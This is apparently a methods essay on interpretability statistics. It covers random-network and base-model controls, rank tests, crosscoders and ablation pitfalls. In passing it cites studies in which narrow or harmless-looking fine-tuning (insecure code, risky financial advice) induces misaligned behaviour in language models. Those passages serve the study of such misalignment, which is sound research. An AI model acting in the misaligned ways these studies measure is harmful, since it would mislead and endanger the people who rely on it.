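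Other searches do find a difference between trained and random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in the raw coordinates of three models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and their random versions 0.60 to 0.68. Almost none of the features passed the paper's threshold in the random networks, though 11 of 175 did in one of them. The random scores were still above chance, so comparing them with chance alone would have suggested that the random networks had learned some structure. The paper attributes these scores to similarities between embeddings that survive random layers.

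### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on language models has a more serious version of the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for multiple tests removes the easy cases, but several incompatible explanations often still fit the same evidence. If a model answers 7 to 2\*3+1, for example, the output alone doesn't show whether it calculated the answer or memorized it. Even an experiment that disables one route to the answer can mislead if the model has another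 route that is enough to produce the 7.

The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions about the model the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured its errors. They should then report the uncertainty and compare the result with suitable null models, such as random networks or shuffled labels. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

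Three experiments, each with 100 random networks, show how the comparison can change the conclusion. In the first, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the hidden states of the language model BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. This makes sense, because words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" indicate the sentiment, and their vectors stay distinguishable after passing through random layers.

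In the second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers did clearly better than the random networks. The third used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's hidden states for their names. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which explained about 45% of the variance on their own. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly above the embeddings' 45%. By the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

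That last figure is large because the random networks gave nearly identical scores, so even a modest improvement was many standard deviations from their mean. A large test statistic doesn't imply a large improvement, so we should report the size of the improvement along with its significance.

### How many control networks are enough?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a rank test, which applies the counting rule for surrogate data to m control networks:

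p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the trained model) / (m + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, the trained model would be equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in a ranking with m controls. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(m + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. This minimum is 0.5 with one control, 0.05 with 19 and 0.0099 with 100, so the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 controls.

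If we test 12 layers separately and divide the threshold of 0.05 by 12, we need at least 239 controls. It's usually easier to take each network's highest score over all layers and rank those scores. That is a single test, so the minimum is 19 again. Random networks need no training, so even 239 may be practical for a small model.

Several trained networks make the test more powerful. If there are k trained and m untrained networks, all independent, the chance that every trained one ranks above every untrained one is

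1 / C(k + m, k),

where C(k + m, k) is the number of ways to choose k networks from k + m. For three trained and three untrained networks, that is 1/20, or 0.05. This design also supports a broader conclusion, because it includes more than one training run.

### What one untrained control can show

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) apply such controls to the kind of path people like to plot. They ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, averaged the hidden states of each prompt's tokens at every layer, and treated the averages as a path.

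They report four findings. Prompts about related things, such as animals, moved closer together in the middle and later layers relative to other prompts. Paths turned by 0.71 to 0.83 radians per step for reasoning prompts, compared with 0.27 to 0.31 for small changes of wording. The hidden states of an ambiguous word such as "bank" moved apart when its contexts gave it different meanings. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers went through three phases, which they call encoding, elaboration and output preparation.

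Their controls include shuffled category labels, shuffled layers, an untrained version of each model, and several projection methods. Shuffling the labels lowered the peak of the measure from between 0.41 and 0.58 to 0.02 or 0.03, which supports the first finding. In the untrained networks, the difference in turning angle between kinds of prompt fell below 0.05 radians, and the three phases disappeared. The abstract says that all four effects vanish with shuffled layers and random networks, but the paper gives figures from the untrained networks only for the turning angle and the three phases.

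The untrained control uses only one seed for each architecture, so a rank test against it can't give a p-value below 0.5, however large the difference. The paper's much smaller p-values compare groups of prompts within a model, so they don't measure how much random networks vary.

The results also have more ordinary explanations. In an untrained network, successive updates should be nearly at right angles, so almost every path should turn by about 1.57 radians whatever the prompt, with little difference between tasks. By this standard, even the reasoning paths in the trained models were unusually straight. The paper's result still suggests that the differences between tasks come from training, but not that they measure reasoning.

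The untrained networks may lack the phases partly because of the size of their weights. The cosine between neighbouring layers stayed above 0.92 in these networks, so an update at right angles to the state would be less than 43% as long as the state. Random weights matched in size to the trained ones, which Heap and colleagues used, might produce larger changes at some layers without any learned phases.

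The evidence for the third finding is harder to assess. The text reports a 5.6-fold increase in the distance between the two meanings of an ambiguous word in GPT-2, but the distances it gives, 0.11 and 0.67, have a ratio of about 6.1. The caption of the corresponding plot gives a ratio of 6.5, which it attributes to "mock data". This result shouldn't carry much weight until someone repeats the measurement.

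### Random networks are not empty

One objection to all these comparisons is that a random network carries real information about its input. A probe that finds parts of speech in it is correct, because the words do reveal their parts of speech. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and says that a layer that fails to beat the random networks may still contain the information. A trained model may also make good use of structure that its embeddings supply.

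Most plots of hidden states are used to argue that the model has learned to compute something. If untrained networks give the same result, the result isn't evidence for that claim, though the claim may still be true.

A probe can work better on a trained model than on untrained ones even if the trained model doesn't do the computation the probe is meant to detect, because training changes much else. Suppose a flexible probe reads a 6 from the hidden state at the equals sign of 2\*3+1=. An untrained transformer's attention also mixes information from earlier tokens into that state, so the probe might recover the 2 and the 3 and multiply them itself. If the probe works better on the trained model than on 19 untrained ones, training has made a difference. But training may only have made the two digits easier to read, with the probe still doing the multiplication.

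## Which model and which prompts should the plot be compared with?

We should compare the plot with one from a model that differs only in the training or design feature under test, and with plots for prompts that don't call for the claimed computation. For many claims, an untrained network can't isolate that feature, because it lacks everything that training provides. Suppose someone tunes a model on worked arithmetic, plots its hidden states while it reads 2\*3+1=, and says the tuning taught it to compute the product first. The natural comparison is the same model before tuning, its matched base model.

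### What has to match

A tuned model starts from the weights of its base, so the two share an architecture and usually keep nearly the same coordinates. We can therefore subtract their hidden states directly, which we can't do with two training runs from different seeds. At a given layer and token, the shift is

δ = h(tuned) − h(base).

Comparing a model before and after tuning isolates the effect of the tuning only if everything else is the same. Both runs must record the hidden state at the same hook point and use the same numerical precision, since rounding one model's weights to 4 bits also changes its hidden states. They also need the same tokenizer, because splitting the text differently can shift later tokens to new positions.

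A chat model is harder to compare with its base model, because the base model may not have been trained on the markers that separate the turns of a chat. If only the chat model gets the markers, the inputs differ, and if both get them, the base model has to process unfamiliar tokens. Running both models with and without the markers shows how much the markers affect the plots.

### Feed both models the same tokens

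The most common mistake is to let each model write its own answer and then compare the plots. The tuned model might write "2\*3 is 6, so the answer is 7", while the base model writes "7" and starts a new sum. Their curves will differ at the third token because the tokens differ, even if the tuning didn't change how the model processes a given text.

To compare a tuned model with its base on the same text, we can fix the text in advance and feed it to both, ignoring what either would have written next. The choice of text still matters because text written by the tuned model will be more predictable to that model than to the base. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, let both models answer the same prompts and then run each answer through both models. With all four combinations, we can see whether the models differ on the same text and whether the difference depends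 on which model wrote it.

### Subtract twice

Feeding both models the same tokens doesn't show that a difference has anything to do with arithmetic. For that we also need control prompts. We might use "Compute 2\*3+1=" as the task and "Repeat 2\*3+1=" as the control, which differ in one word. Here are invented values for the height of a curve at the equals sign, averaged over many such prompts:

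| | Compute | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Tuned model | 9.0 | 7.5 |

On the task prompts, tuning raised the curve by 5.0. But it also raised it by 4.5 on prompts that only require copying. The difference of differences is

(9.0 − 4.0) − (7.5 − 3.0) = 0.5,

so only a tenth of the apparent effect is specific to the task.

Even this 0.5 depends on the scale. Tuning multiplied the task value by 2.25 and the control value by 2.5, so in relative terms the task value changed less. Ratios are the better choice if tuning mainly makes hidden states longer, as happens in some chat models. It's best to choose the scale before looking at the results. We can also calculate the difference of differences for each pair of prompts and report how much it varies, but we can't use that variation to predict how another tuning run would turn out.

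The same comparison works with directions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), a study of how harmless training data can lead to harmful behaviour, measures the shift δ at the last token of each query and compares the shifts by their cosines. Training and evaluation queries shifted in much more similar directions than training and control queries did. A shift common to all text would have made the training and control shifts similar too.

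### A model tuned on something else

Tuning can change hidden states on text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They fed each model and its original the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged δ at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the training subject. An AI agent with this information identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. Without it, an agent that could question the models up to 50 times did so for 39%.

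δ cancels in the difference of differences if it is the same on every prompt, but it may not if it varies with the wording or format. A sham-tuned model helps separate such side effects from the effect of interest. We tune another copy of the base model on unrelated data, with the same settings and number of steps, and put it in the base model's place in the table.

The unrelated data used to tune the sham model should be as narrow as the arithmetic data. The same study found that broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace, and that mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the trace considerably. A sham model tuned on varied text would therefore change less, so the arithmetic model could look special only because its training data were repetitive.

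A stricter sham keeps the prompts but shuffles the answers among them. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses controls of this kind, with the same possible answers, data order and number of updates as the real training. For arithmetic, 2\*3+1 might be paired with the answer to 4\*5+2. The sham model is trained on the same digits and signs but can't learn the calculation from them. It may, however, learn to ignore the digits, which would suppress arithmetic the base model could already do. A sham with unrelated data doesn't have this drawback, so it is worth training both.

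We also need to measure the sham model rather than assume it stayed the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly every harmful training set with a harmless one that has the same prompts, domain and format. Across 104 control models, the average change in the overall misalignment score was close to zero (−0.023). But one model reached 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. For that model, some of the change after training on insecure code may come from training on code in general. These scores measure behaviour, but harmless training can change hidden states too.

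### Matching a looped model

A looped model has no base that differs only in the loop, so researchers have to train one. Geiping and colleagues trained a non-recurrent twin of Huginn with the same number of parameters, on the same data and in the same way, for 180 billion tokens. They compared it with a copy of Huginn saved at the same point in training. The scores below are percentages, and the ranges for GSM8K reflect two ways of matching answers:

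| Test | Twin | Huginn, 32 steps | Huginn, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 1.8–2.2 | 9.0–10.2 | 0.0–0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (hard school science) | 27.0 | 29.2 | 23.7 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 46.4 | 53.6 | 34.0 |
| SciQ (science facts) | 73.2 | 80.6 | 54.1 |

Huginn and its twin had the same data, tokenizer and number of weights, so none of these explains Huginn's higher scores. But Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters, took about as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer. If computation grows in proportion to parameters, training the twin took about a ninth as much. So the comparison doesn't show whether the loop itself helps or whether any extra computation would have done as well.

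A twin matched by computation would address this, but it would no longer have the same number of parameters. An ordinary model as deep as Huginn at 32 recursion steps would need separate weights for all 132 layers, while Huginn stores weights for only eight. Since no single twin can match both computation and parameters, a claim about looping needs a comparison with each kind of twin.

The scores also give mixed support to the paper's claim that the loop helps most on harder tasks. Huginn scored about five times as high as the twin on GSM8K. But on ARC-Challenge, which the paper gives as an example of a harder task, it beat the twin by only 2.2 points, compared with 7.4 on the easier SciQ. The claim looks better if we subtract the 25% expected from guessing, because Huginn's ARC-Challenge score is then about twice the twin's.

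Running Huginn for one step can't replace a comparison with the twin. Huginn's one-step scores hardly improved between 180 and 800 billion training tokens, and Geiping and colleagues conclude that all further progress came from the repeated steps. But the closing layers were very rarely trained to produce an answer from the state after a single step.

We can't learn what Huginn's orbits do from its non-recurrent twin, either. Geiping and colleagues compared only the two models' test scores, and the twin has no recursion steps to plot.

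### Prompts without the computation

A good control prompt has the same length, format and vocabulary as the task prompt but doesn't require the claimed computation. "Repeat 2\*3+1=" comes close, although the model may work out the product anyway. It is also useful to compare 2\*3+1 with 2\*2+3. Both equal 7, so if their curves differ, the final answer can't be the reason. The difference could come from the products, which are 6 and 4, but it could also come from the digits in the prompts. Each control leaves some other explanation open, so it makes sense to use several.

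*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much prompt length alone can move a hidden state. The study measured how far the state moves when a prompt includes worked examples, using 1 minus the cosine between the states with and without them. The examples made the prompts five to eight times longer, so Ovcharov repeated the measurement with random text of the same length in their place. The random text produced 79% as much movement as the real examples in Llama 3.3 70B and 14% as much in Granite 8B.

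Ovcharov states in the abstract that length accounts for 40% to 79% of the movement, but the figures for the 12 individual models range from 11% to 79%, and only two exceed 50%. Llama had the highest figure and was the only model Ovcharov ran with 4-bit weights, so precision was not matched. Ovcharov also reports that subtracting the movement caused by random text reverses the relationship between movement and accuracy, but the subtraction only strengthened it. After subtraction, models whose states moved more gained more from the examples, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models. The correlation was already positive before subtraction. Ovcharov reports it as 0.20, and the values listed for each model give a rank correlation of about 0.41.

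Random text is also an imperfect control, because it differs from real examples in vocabulary and grammar as well as meaning. Subtracting the two cosine measures assumes that they are additive, which is roughly true only for small movements in unrelated directions.

### What survived in "Identity as Attractor"

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) uses an unusually large number of matched prompts. It studies a document meant to help an AI agent keep its identity between sessions by describing the agent's priorities, memory and way of reasoning. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases of this document and seven similar documents for other agents, such as a fitness coach and a legal adviser. He ran them all through Llama 3.1 8B and averaged the hidden states over each document. The original and its paraphrases formed a tight cluster, which he calls "attractor-like".

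The control agents differed from the original in both meaning and layout. Vasilenko therefore wrote three more documents with the same headings, commands and length as the original but about other agents. He also paraphrased the document for one control agent, a financial analyst. The average cosine distances at layer 24 were:

| Documents compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original and its paraphrases, with one another | 0.0070 |
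| The same group with other agents' documents | 0.0221 |
| The same group with other agents' documents in the same layout | 0.0182 |
| The financial analyst's paraphrases, with one another | 0.0084 |

The cluster remained after controlling for layout. Matching the layout closed about a quarter of the gap in Llama and almost none of it at the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, so most of the separation depends on what the documents are about.

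The claim that identity documents are special held up much less well. The financial analyst's paraphrases clustered almost as tightly as the original's, and Vasilenko acknowledges that paraphrases of any coherent document form a cluster. Vasilenko attributes the small difference in tightness to the original being longer and more elaborate, giving lengths of 609 and 146 words. But the paper also reports that all the control documents were within 15% of the original's length in tokens, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Until someone compares paraphrases of equal length, the difference may have nothing to do with identity.

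The clusters appeared only when Vasilenko averaged over all tokens. At the last token, the paraphrases were no closer to one another than to the other agents' documents. Since every hidden state includes the embedding of its own token, an average over a document partly reflects which words it contains, and paraphrases share many words. Averaging only the embeddings would show how much of the clustering comes from vocabulary. The study doesn't show that the model pulls states towards a fixed point, and Vasilenko limits his claim to the geometry of the clusters.

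### Comparing the features of two models

All these comparisons require someone to choose a curve or a distance first. Model diffing looks for differences without that choice, often using a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. It reads both models' hidden states for the same text and describes them with one list of feature strengths f(j), most of them zero. It then rebuilds each model's state using that model's own direction d(j) for each feature:

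h(base) ≈ b(base) + Σ f(j) d(base, j)

h(tuned) ≈ b(tuned) + Σ f(j) d(tuned, j),

where each b is a constant vector. If a feature's direction has a length near zero in the base but not in the tuned model, it looks as if tuning created the feature.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this reading is often wrong. The original crosscoder keeps its descriptions short with a penalty proportional to

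f(j) × (length of d(base, j) + length of d(tuned, j)).

This penalty can remove a weak feature from the base's list even though the base has it. If a feature contributes an amount c to the base's state and the penalty is λ per unit, the crosscoder minimises (c − x)² + λx, where x is the contribution it assigns. The best choice is x = c − λ/2, or zero if c is less than λ/2.

The penalty can also split one feature into two. Suppose a concept has strength f and a direction of length 1 in both models. One shared feature adds f × (1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty, and two separate features, one for each model, add the same amount, f + f. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and if the feature is split, a concept that was already in the earlier model can look new.

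To detect both errors, the researchers took each supposedly new feature and calculated what amount of it best fits each model's hidden states. They then divided the base model's amount by the tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features the original crosscoder had labelled as chat-only failed this test.

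They largely fixed the problem with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their size. Splitting a concept into two features then uses up two of the limited places instead of one. To test the new features, they added them to the base model's hidden state and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens they scored, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%.

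Over full responses, the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder couldn't rebuild accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as its features did. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. The markers matter here too, since 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on them.

A standard crosscoder is trained to reconstruct the whole state, so most of its features represent what the models share, and it misses some of their differences. To find these, Kassem and colleagues later reserved features for the shift δ and added an error term for it. Their method found features that changed behaviour in ten narrowly tuned models, but it did no better than methods without sparse autoencoders, such as the simple subtraction used in the study of narrow tuning.

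Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different architectures and tokenizers by aligning their tokens. They assigned some features to only one model from the start, so the "exclusive" label alone is not evidence that the models differ. On artificial data where the truly exclusive concepts were known, their method found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but usually also more false ones. For real models, they trained a separate linear map to translate each feature into the other model and checked whether it had the same effect there. By this test, features from their method were exclusive more often than those from a standard crosscoder.

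### Do reasoning models gain new mechanisms?

Researchers have used matched base models to ask whether training a model to reason gives it new mechanisms or teaches it to use existing ones. The answer seems to depend on the training method. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds, depending on the model, and trained a vector for each kind that pushes the base model towards producing such sentences. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model processes the same text. Where the two models would choose different tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determines which vector to add.

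The hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The reported figure for models trained to imitate another model's reasoning is 11%, but the paper's individual results give that average only if we include a model that also had reinforcement learning. The four purely imitative models average about 8%. The best-matched comparison is between two models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Across three sets of maths problems, the hybrid closed 49% to 94% of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 13% to 32% for the imitative one.

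In tests on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, random vectors of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base, so the learned directions mattered. The base still needed the reasoning model to determine when to apply them. The low figure for imitation could mean that imitation teaches new mechanisms, but Venhoff and colleagues note that their method may have failed to find good vectors.

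Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one of the imitative pairs in more detail, Llama 3.1 8B and a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They fed both models the same reasoning texts and recorded hidden states about 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracks, often with a word such as "Wait". Averaging these states and subtracting the overall average gave one direction for each model, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack about as much as adding its own, but neither direction made the base model backtrack.

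This fits the hybrid's failure on the same pair, where it closed none of the gap on two of the three problem sets and about 1% on the third. The base model already has a direction related to backtracking, but its later layers don't use it the same way. The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it is often active when the model doesn't backtrack, and random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often. A plot of this direction could look similar in the two models even though only one of them backtracks in response to it.

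## Does removing the activity change the answer?

If a model uses the activity behind a curve, removing that activity should make its answers worse. Ablation tests this by overwriting part of the model's activity while it runs and measuring how the output changes. Neither a worse answer nor an unchanged one proves whether the model used the activity. To interpret either result, we need to know what replaced the activity and what happens when we remove something else of the same size.

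### How to run the test

Suppose a plot suggests that one direction in the hidden state at layer 15 carries the product while a model reads 2\*3+1=. A fair test goes like this:

1. Choose the layer, the tokens and the direction on one set of prompts, and use new prompts from then on.
2. Write down which results would count against the claim.
3. Run the new prompts normally and record the log-probability of each right answer.
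4. Run them again with the target overwritten, and record the drop.
5. Repeat step 4 with many random targets of the same kind and size.

If the direction d has length 1, the overwritten state is

h′ = h − (h·d)d + c d,

where h·d is the amount of d in the original state and c is the amount that replaces it. Every direction at right angles to d stays as it was.

### What to put in its place

Zero ablation sets c to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the average of h·d over a reference set of prompts. Resampling ablation sets it to the value from another prompt chosen at random, and repeats this for many prompts. The last two can give different results. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts one average value, whereas resampling averages the effects of many values that really occur.

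Zeroing part of a hidden state can break a model even if that part carries almost no information. For example, a hidden state might have the coordinates (20, 1, 1, 1), where the first stays between 19 and 21 for every prompt. RMSNorm divides this state by its root mean square, about 10.04. Zeroing the first coordinate lowers the root mean square to 0.87, so the other three reach the next layer almost 12 times as large as usual. Replacing the first coordinate with its average across prompts would change almost nothing. Tests that zero plotted activity are prone to this problem because the most striking curves often come from extreme coordinates.

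Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts a value that later layers treat as information about a different prompt, or that they have never processed. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. A constant contains no information about the prompt, so any further damage from zeroing, averaging or resampling must come from spoofing. For the median component among the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling, so most of the damage measured by these common methods was spoofing.

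*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant ones outside their normal range. In the paper's experiments, zeroing the discarded components required keeping more of the model to maintain its performance.

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation deletes only the information that varies between the reference prompts. If those prompts were 2\*3+1, 1\*6+4 and 3\*2+5, the average would still contain the product, 6, because all three share it. If the products varied, ablation would remove the particular product but keep the information that the prompt is a calculation.

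Zeroing activity and replacing it with its mean sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five most important heads for GSM8K from Llama 3.1 8B reduced performance by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with means, compared with about 6% for five random heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.988 between the two methods in most of its models. But it used one average over all units, which in those models was so close to zero that the methods were practically identical. In GPT-2, where the averages were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

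### Removing a peak

If the peak of a curve at the equals sign reflects the product, removing the direction there should do more damage than removing it at tokens where the curve is low. But the model also produces its answer at the equals sign, so overwriting almost anything there may hurt. We therefore need random directions in both places. Here are invented drops in log-probability:

| | At the peak | At other tokens |
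|---|---|---|
| Claimed direction | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Random directions | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The difference in differences is (0.90 − 0.15) − (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.15, so only a fifth (0.15 of 0.75) of the claimed direction's extra damage at the peak is specific to it.

Removing a random direction also has to move the hidden state as far as removing the claimed one. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the variance on average. A principal component that accounts for 61% has about 2,500 times as much variance, so removing it would look important by comparison, whatever its role in the computation. A better control is to overwrite a random mixture of other leading components, scaled so that the state moves equally far.

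Three results would count against this claim. Removing the direction might do no more damage at the peak than removing most matched directions. Removing it at other tokens might do just as much damage. Or the ablation might impair "Repeat 2\*3+1=" as much as "Compute 2\*3+1=". Overwriting the whole hidden state at the equals sign once is also a useful check. If even that barely changes the answer, the test could not have detected a smaller effect.

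### Removing a recursion step

In most looped models, skipping a recursion step can't show what that particular step does. To skip step k, we overwrite its state s(k) with the previous state s(k−1). Every step applies the same layers, so skipping any one of 32 steps leaves 31 identical operations from the same starting state, and we get the state the model normally has after step 31. Adding a step at the end restores the original answer. This holds when the model processes the whole prompt together and the update rule doesn't depend on the step number.

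Freezing a single token is more informative. *SwiftLoop* (2026), which uses freezing to save computation, defines it as stopping a token's updates after a chosen step while keeping its stored keys and values available to other tokens. If the 6 forms at the token 3 during step 5, as someone might claim, freezing that token after step 4 should spoil the answer, but freezing it after step 5 should not. If the answer is still correct after the earlier freeze, the later tokens don't need a 6 from that step. If the answer is wrong, the cause may be the missing 6, or the state may have been unfinished in other ways. Applying the same freeze to a prompt that only asks for copying helps separate these, because it should do less harm there if the missing 6 is the cause.

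We can also remove a direction at one step, but the model may put it back. Wang and Reid (2026) tried such interventions on two looped models, Ouro and Huginn, in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro rebuilt the removed content in every loop, so an ablation had to cover all the remaining loops. In Huginn, interventions acted only within about two recursion steps, and the content persisted because the model kept recomputing it from the text it receives at every step. Removing a 6 at step 5 could leave the 7 intact because step 6 makes another 6. An ablation may also fail because it removes too little. One of theirs had no effect when it removed a single direction but did when it removed ten.

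Changing the number of steps can itself take a model out of its normal range. Unlike Huginn, Ouro always ran four loops during training. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that simply repeating a block in a model not trained to loop lowers accuracy by several percentage points, because the later layers receive unfamiliar states. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully looped models are more sensitive to changes in layer order than models that loop only the middle layers. In models that determine their own number of steps, the experimenter should fix that number, as *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) does, to separate the effect of a step from the effect of stopping early.

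### Five attention heads and a thousand random sets

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows that even a simple ablation can go wrong at several points. Huang gave GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, a copying task. Each prompt listed four words and repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang zeroed one head at a time on 100 prompts, picked the five heads whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word, and tested them on another 100 prompts.

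The existing code that Huang was checking zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. The block has already mixed all the heads together by that point, so this does not remove a head. The correct method zeroes a head's values before the mixing. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of top five heads had no head in common.

With the correct method, removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen ones. No set in either group reached 0.412, giving a p-value of 0.001 for each comparison.

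This test is easier to pass than it looks. Huang calculated the controls by averaging the results for single heads rather than removing five heads at once. The ranking of the heads was also almost the same on both halves of the prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the top five from one half were nearly certain to beat random sets on the other. The result shows that these heads reliably matter more than most on such prompts, but not that they do the copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where removing a head can affect almost all later computation.

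Huang therefore tested the same heads on simple additions. Removing them did only 0.139 nats more damage on copying than on addition (p = 0.078), so about two thirds of the damage appeared on both tasks. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The difference was clearer in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, at 0.492 nats (p = 0.001). Huang concludes that the heads of GPT-2 small have a repeatable effect beyond matched controls, but that the evidence doesn't support a specific role in copying. Huang used zeroing for all the ablations, so spoofing may account for some of the effect.

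Accuracy would have been misleading here because of a floor effect. GPT-2 small got none of the 200 additions right, so removing the heads couldn't have lowered its accuracy on addition, and any drop in copying would have looked entirely specific to copying. Copying accuracy was 99.5%, near the upper limit, where a model can lose much of its confidence without changing its answer. Log-probability can still change in both cases. But a task the model can't do is a weak control, because there is no working calculation to disrupt.

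### When the choice of random heads decides the result

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removed groups of heads and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. The model had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting B after A if B had followed A earlier in the text. In one control for Pythia 1B, removing 11 random heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%.

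Xu then repeated the control with eight other random choices:

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | First random choice | Average of eight others | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

Xu found no consistent mechanism for the jump in Pythia and attributes it mostly to the choice of heads. Xu recommends at least five random choices if the control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough if the effect is small. The Pythia results are a reason to use several every time, because some choices destroyed most of the ability and others multiplied it. A single choice could easily have landed near 4% by luck and looked reassuring. The rank test described earlier would need at least 19 random choices.

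### When a used part looks idle

A model can lose a part that it uses and still answer correctly, because other parts compensate. Suppose a model needs the intermediate value 6 to reach the answer 7, and two attention heads can each supply the 6. Removing either head alone doesn't change the answer, so we might wrongly conclude that neither matters. We have to remove both to see that the model depends on them.

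The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from a margin of 2.57. Eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

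The same pattern appears in a 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. The intact model's accuracy was 84.3%. Removing any one of four heads reduced it to between 59.6% and 83.1%, depending on the head, and removing all four reduced it to 15.1%. Removing four control heads from the same layer did not reduce accuracy, which was 84.7%.

Part of compensation may come from the loss of an opposing influence, although researchers first explained it as a response to damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which an early component adds x to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3x instead of x, even though no backup has taken over.

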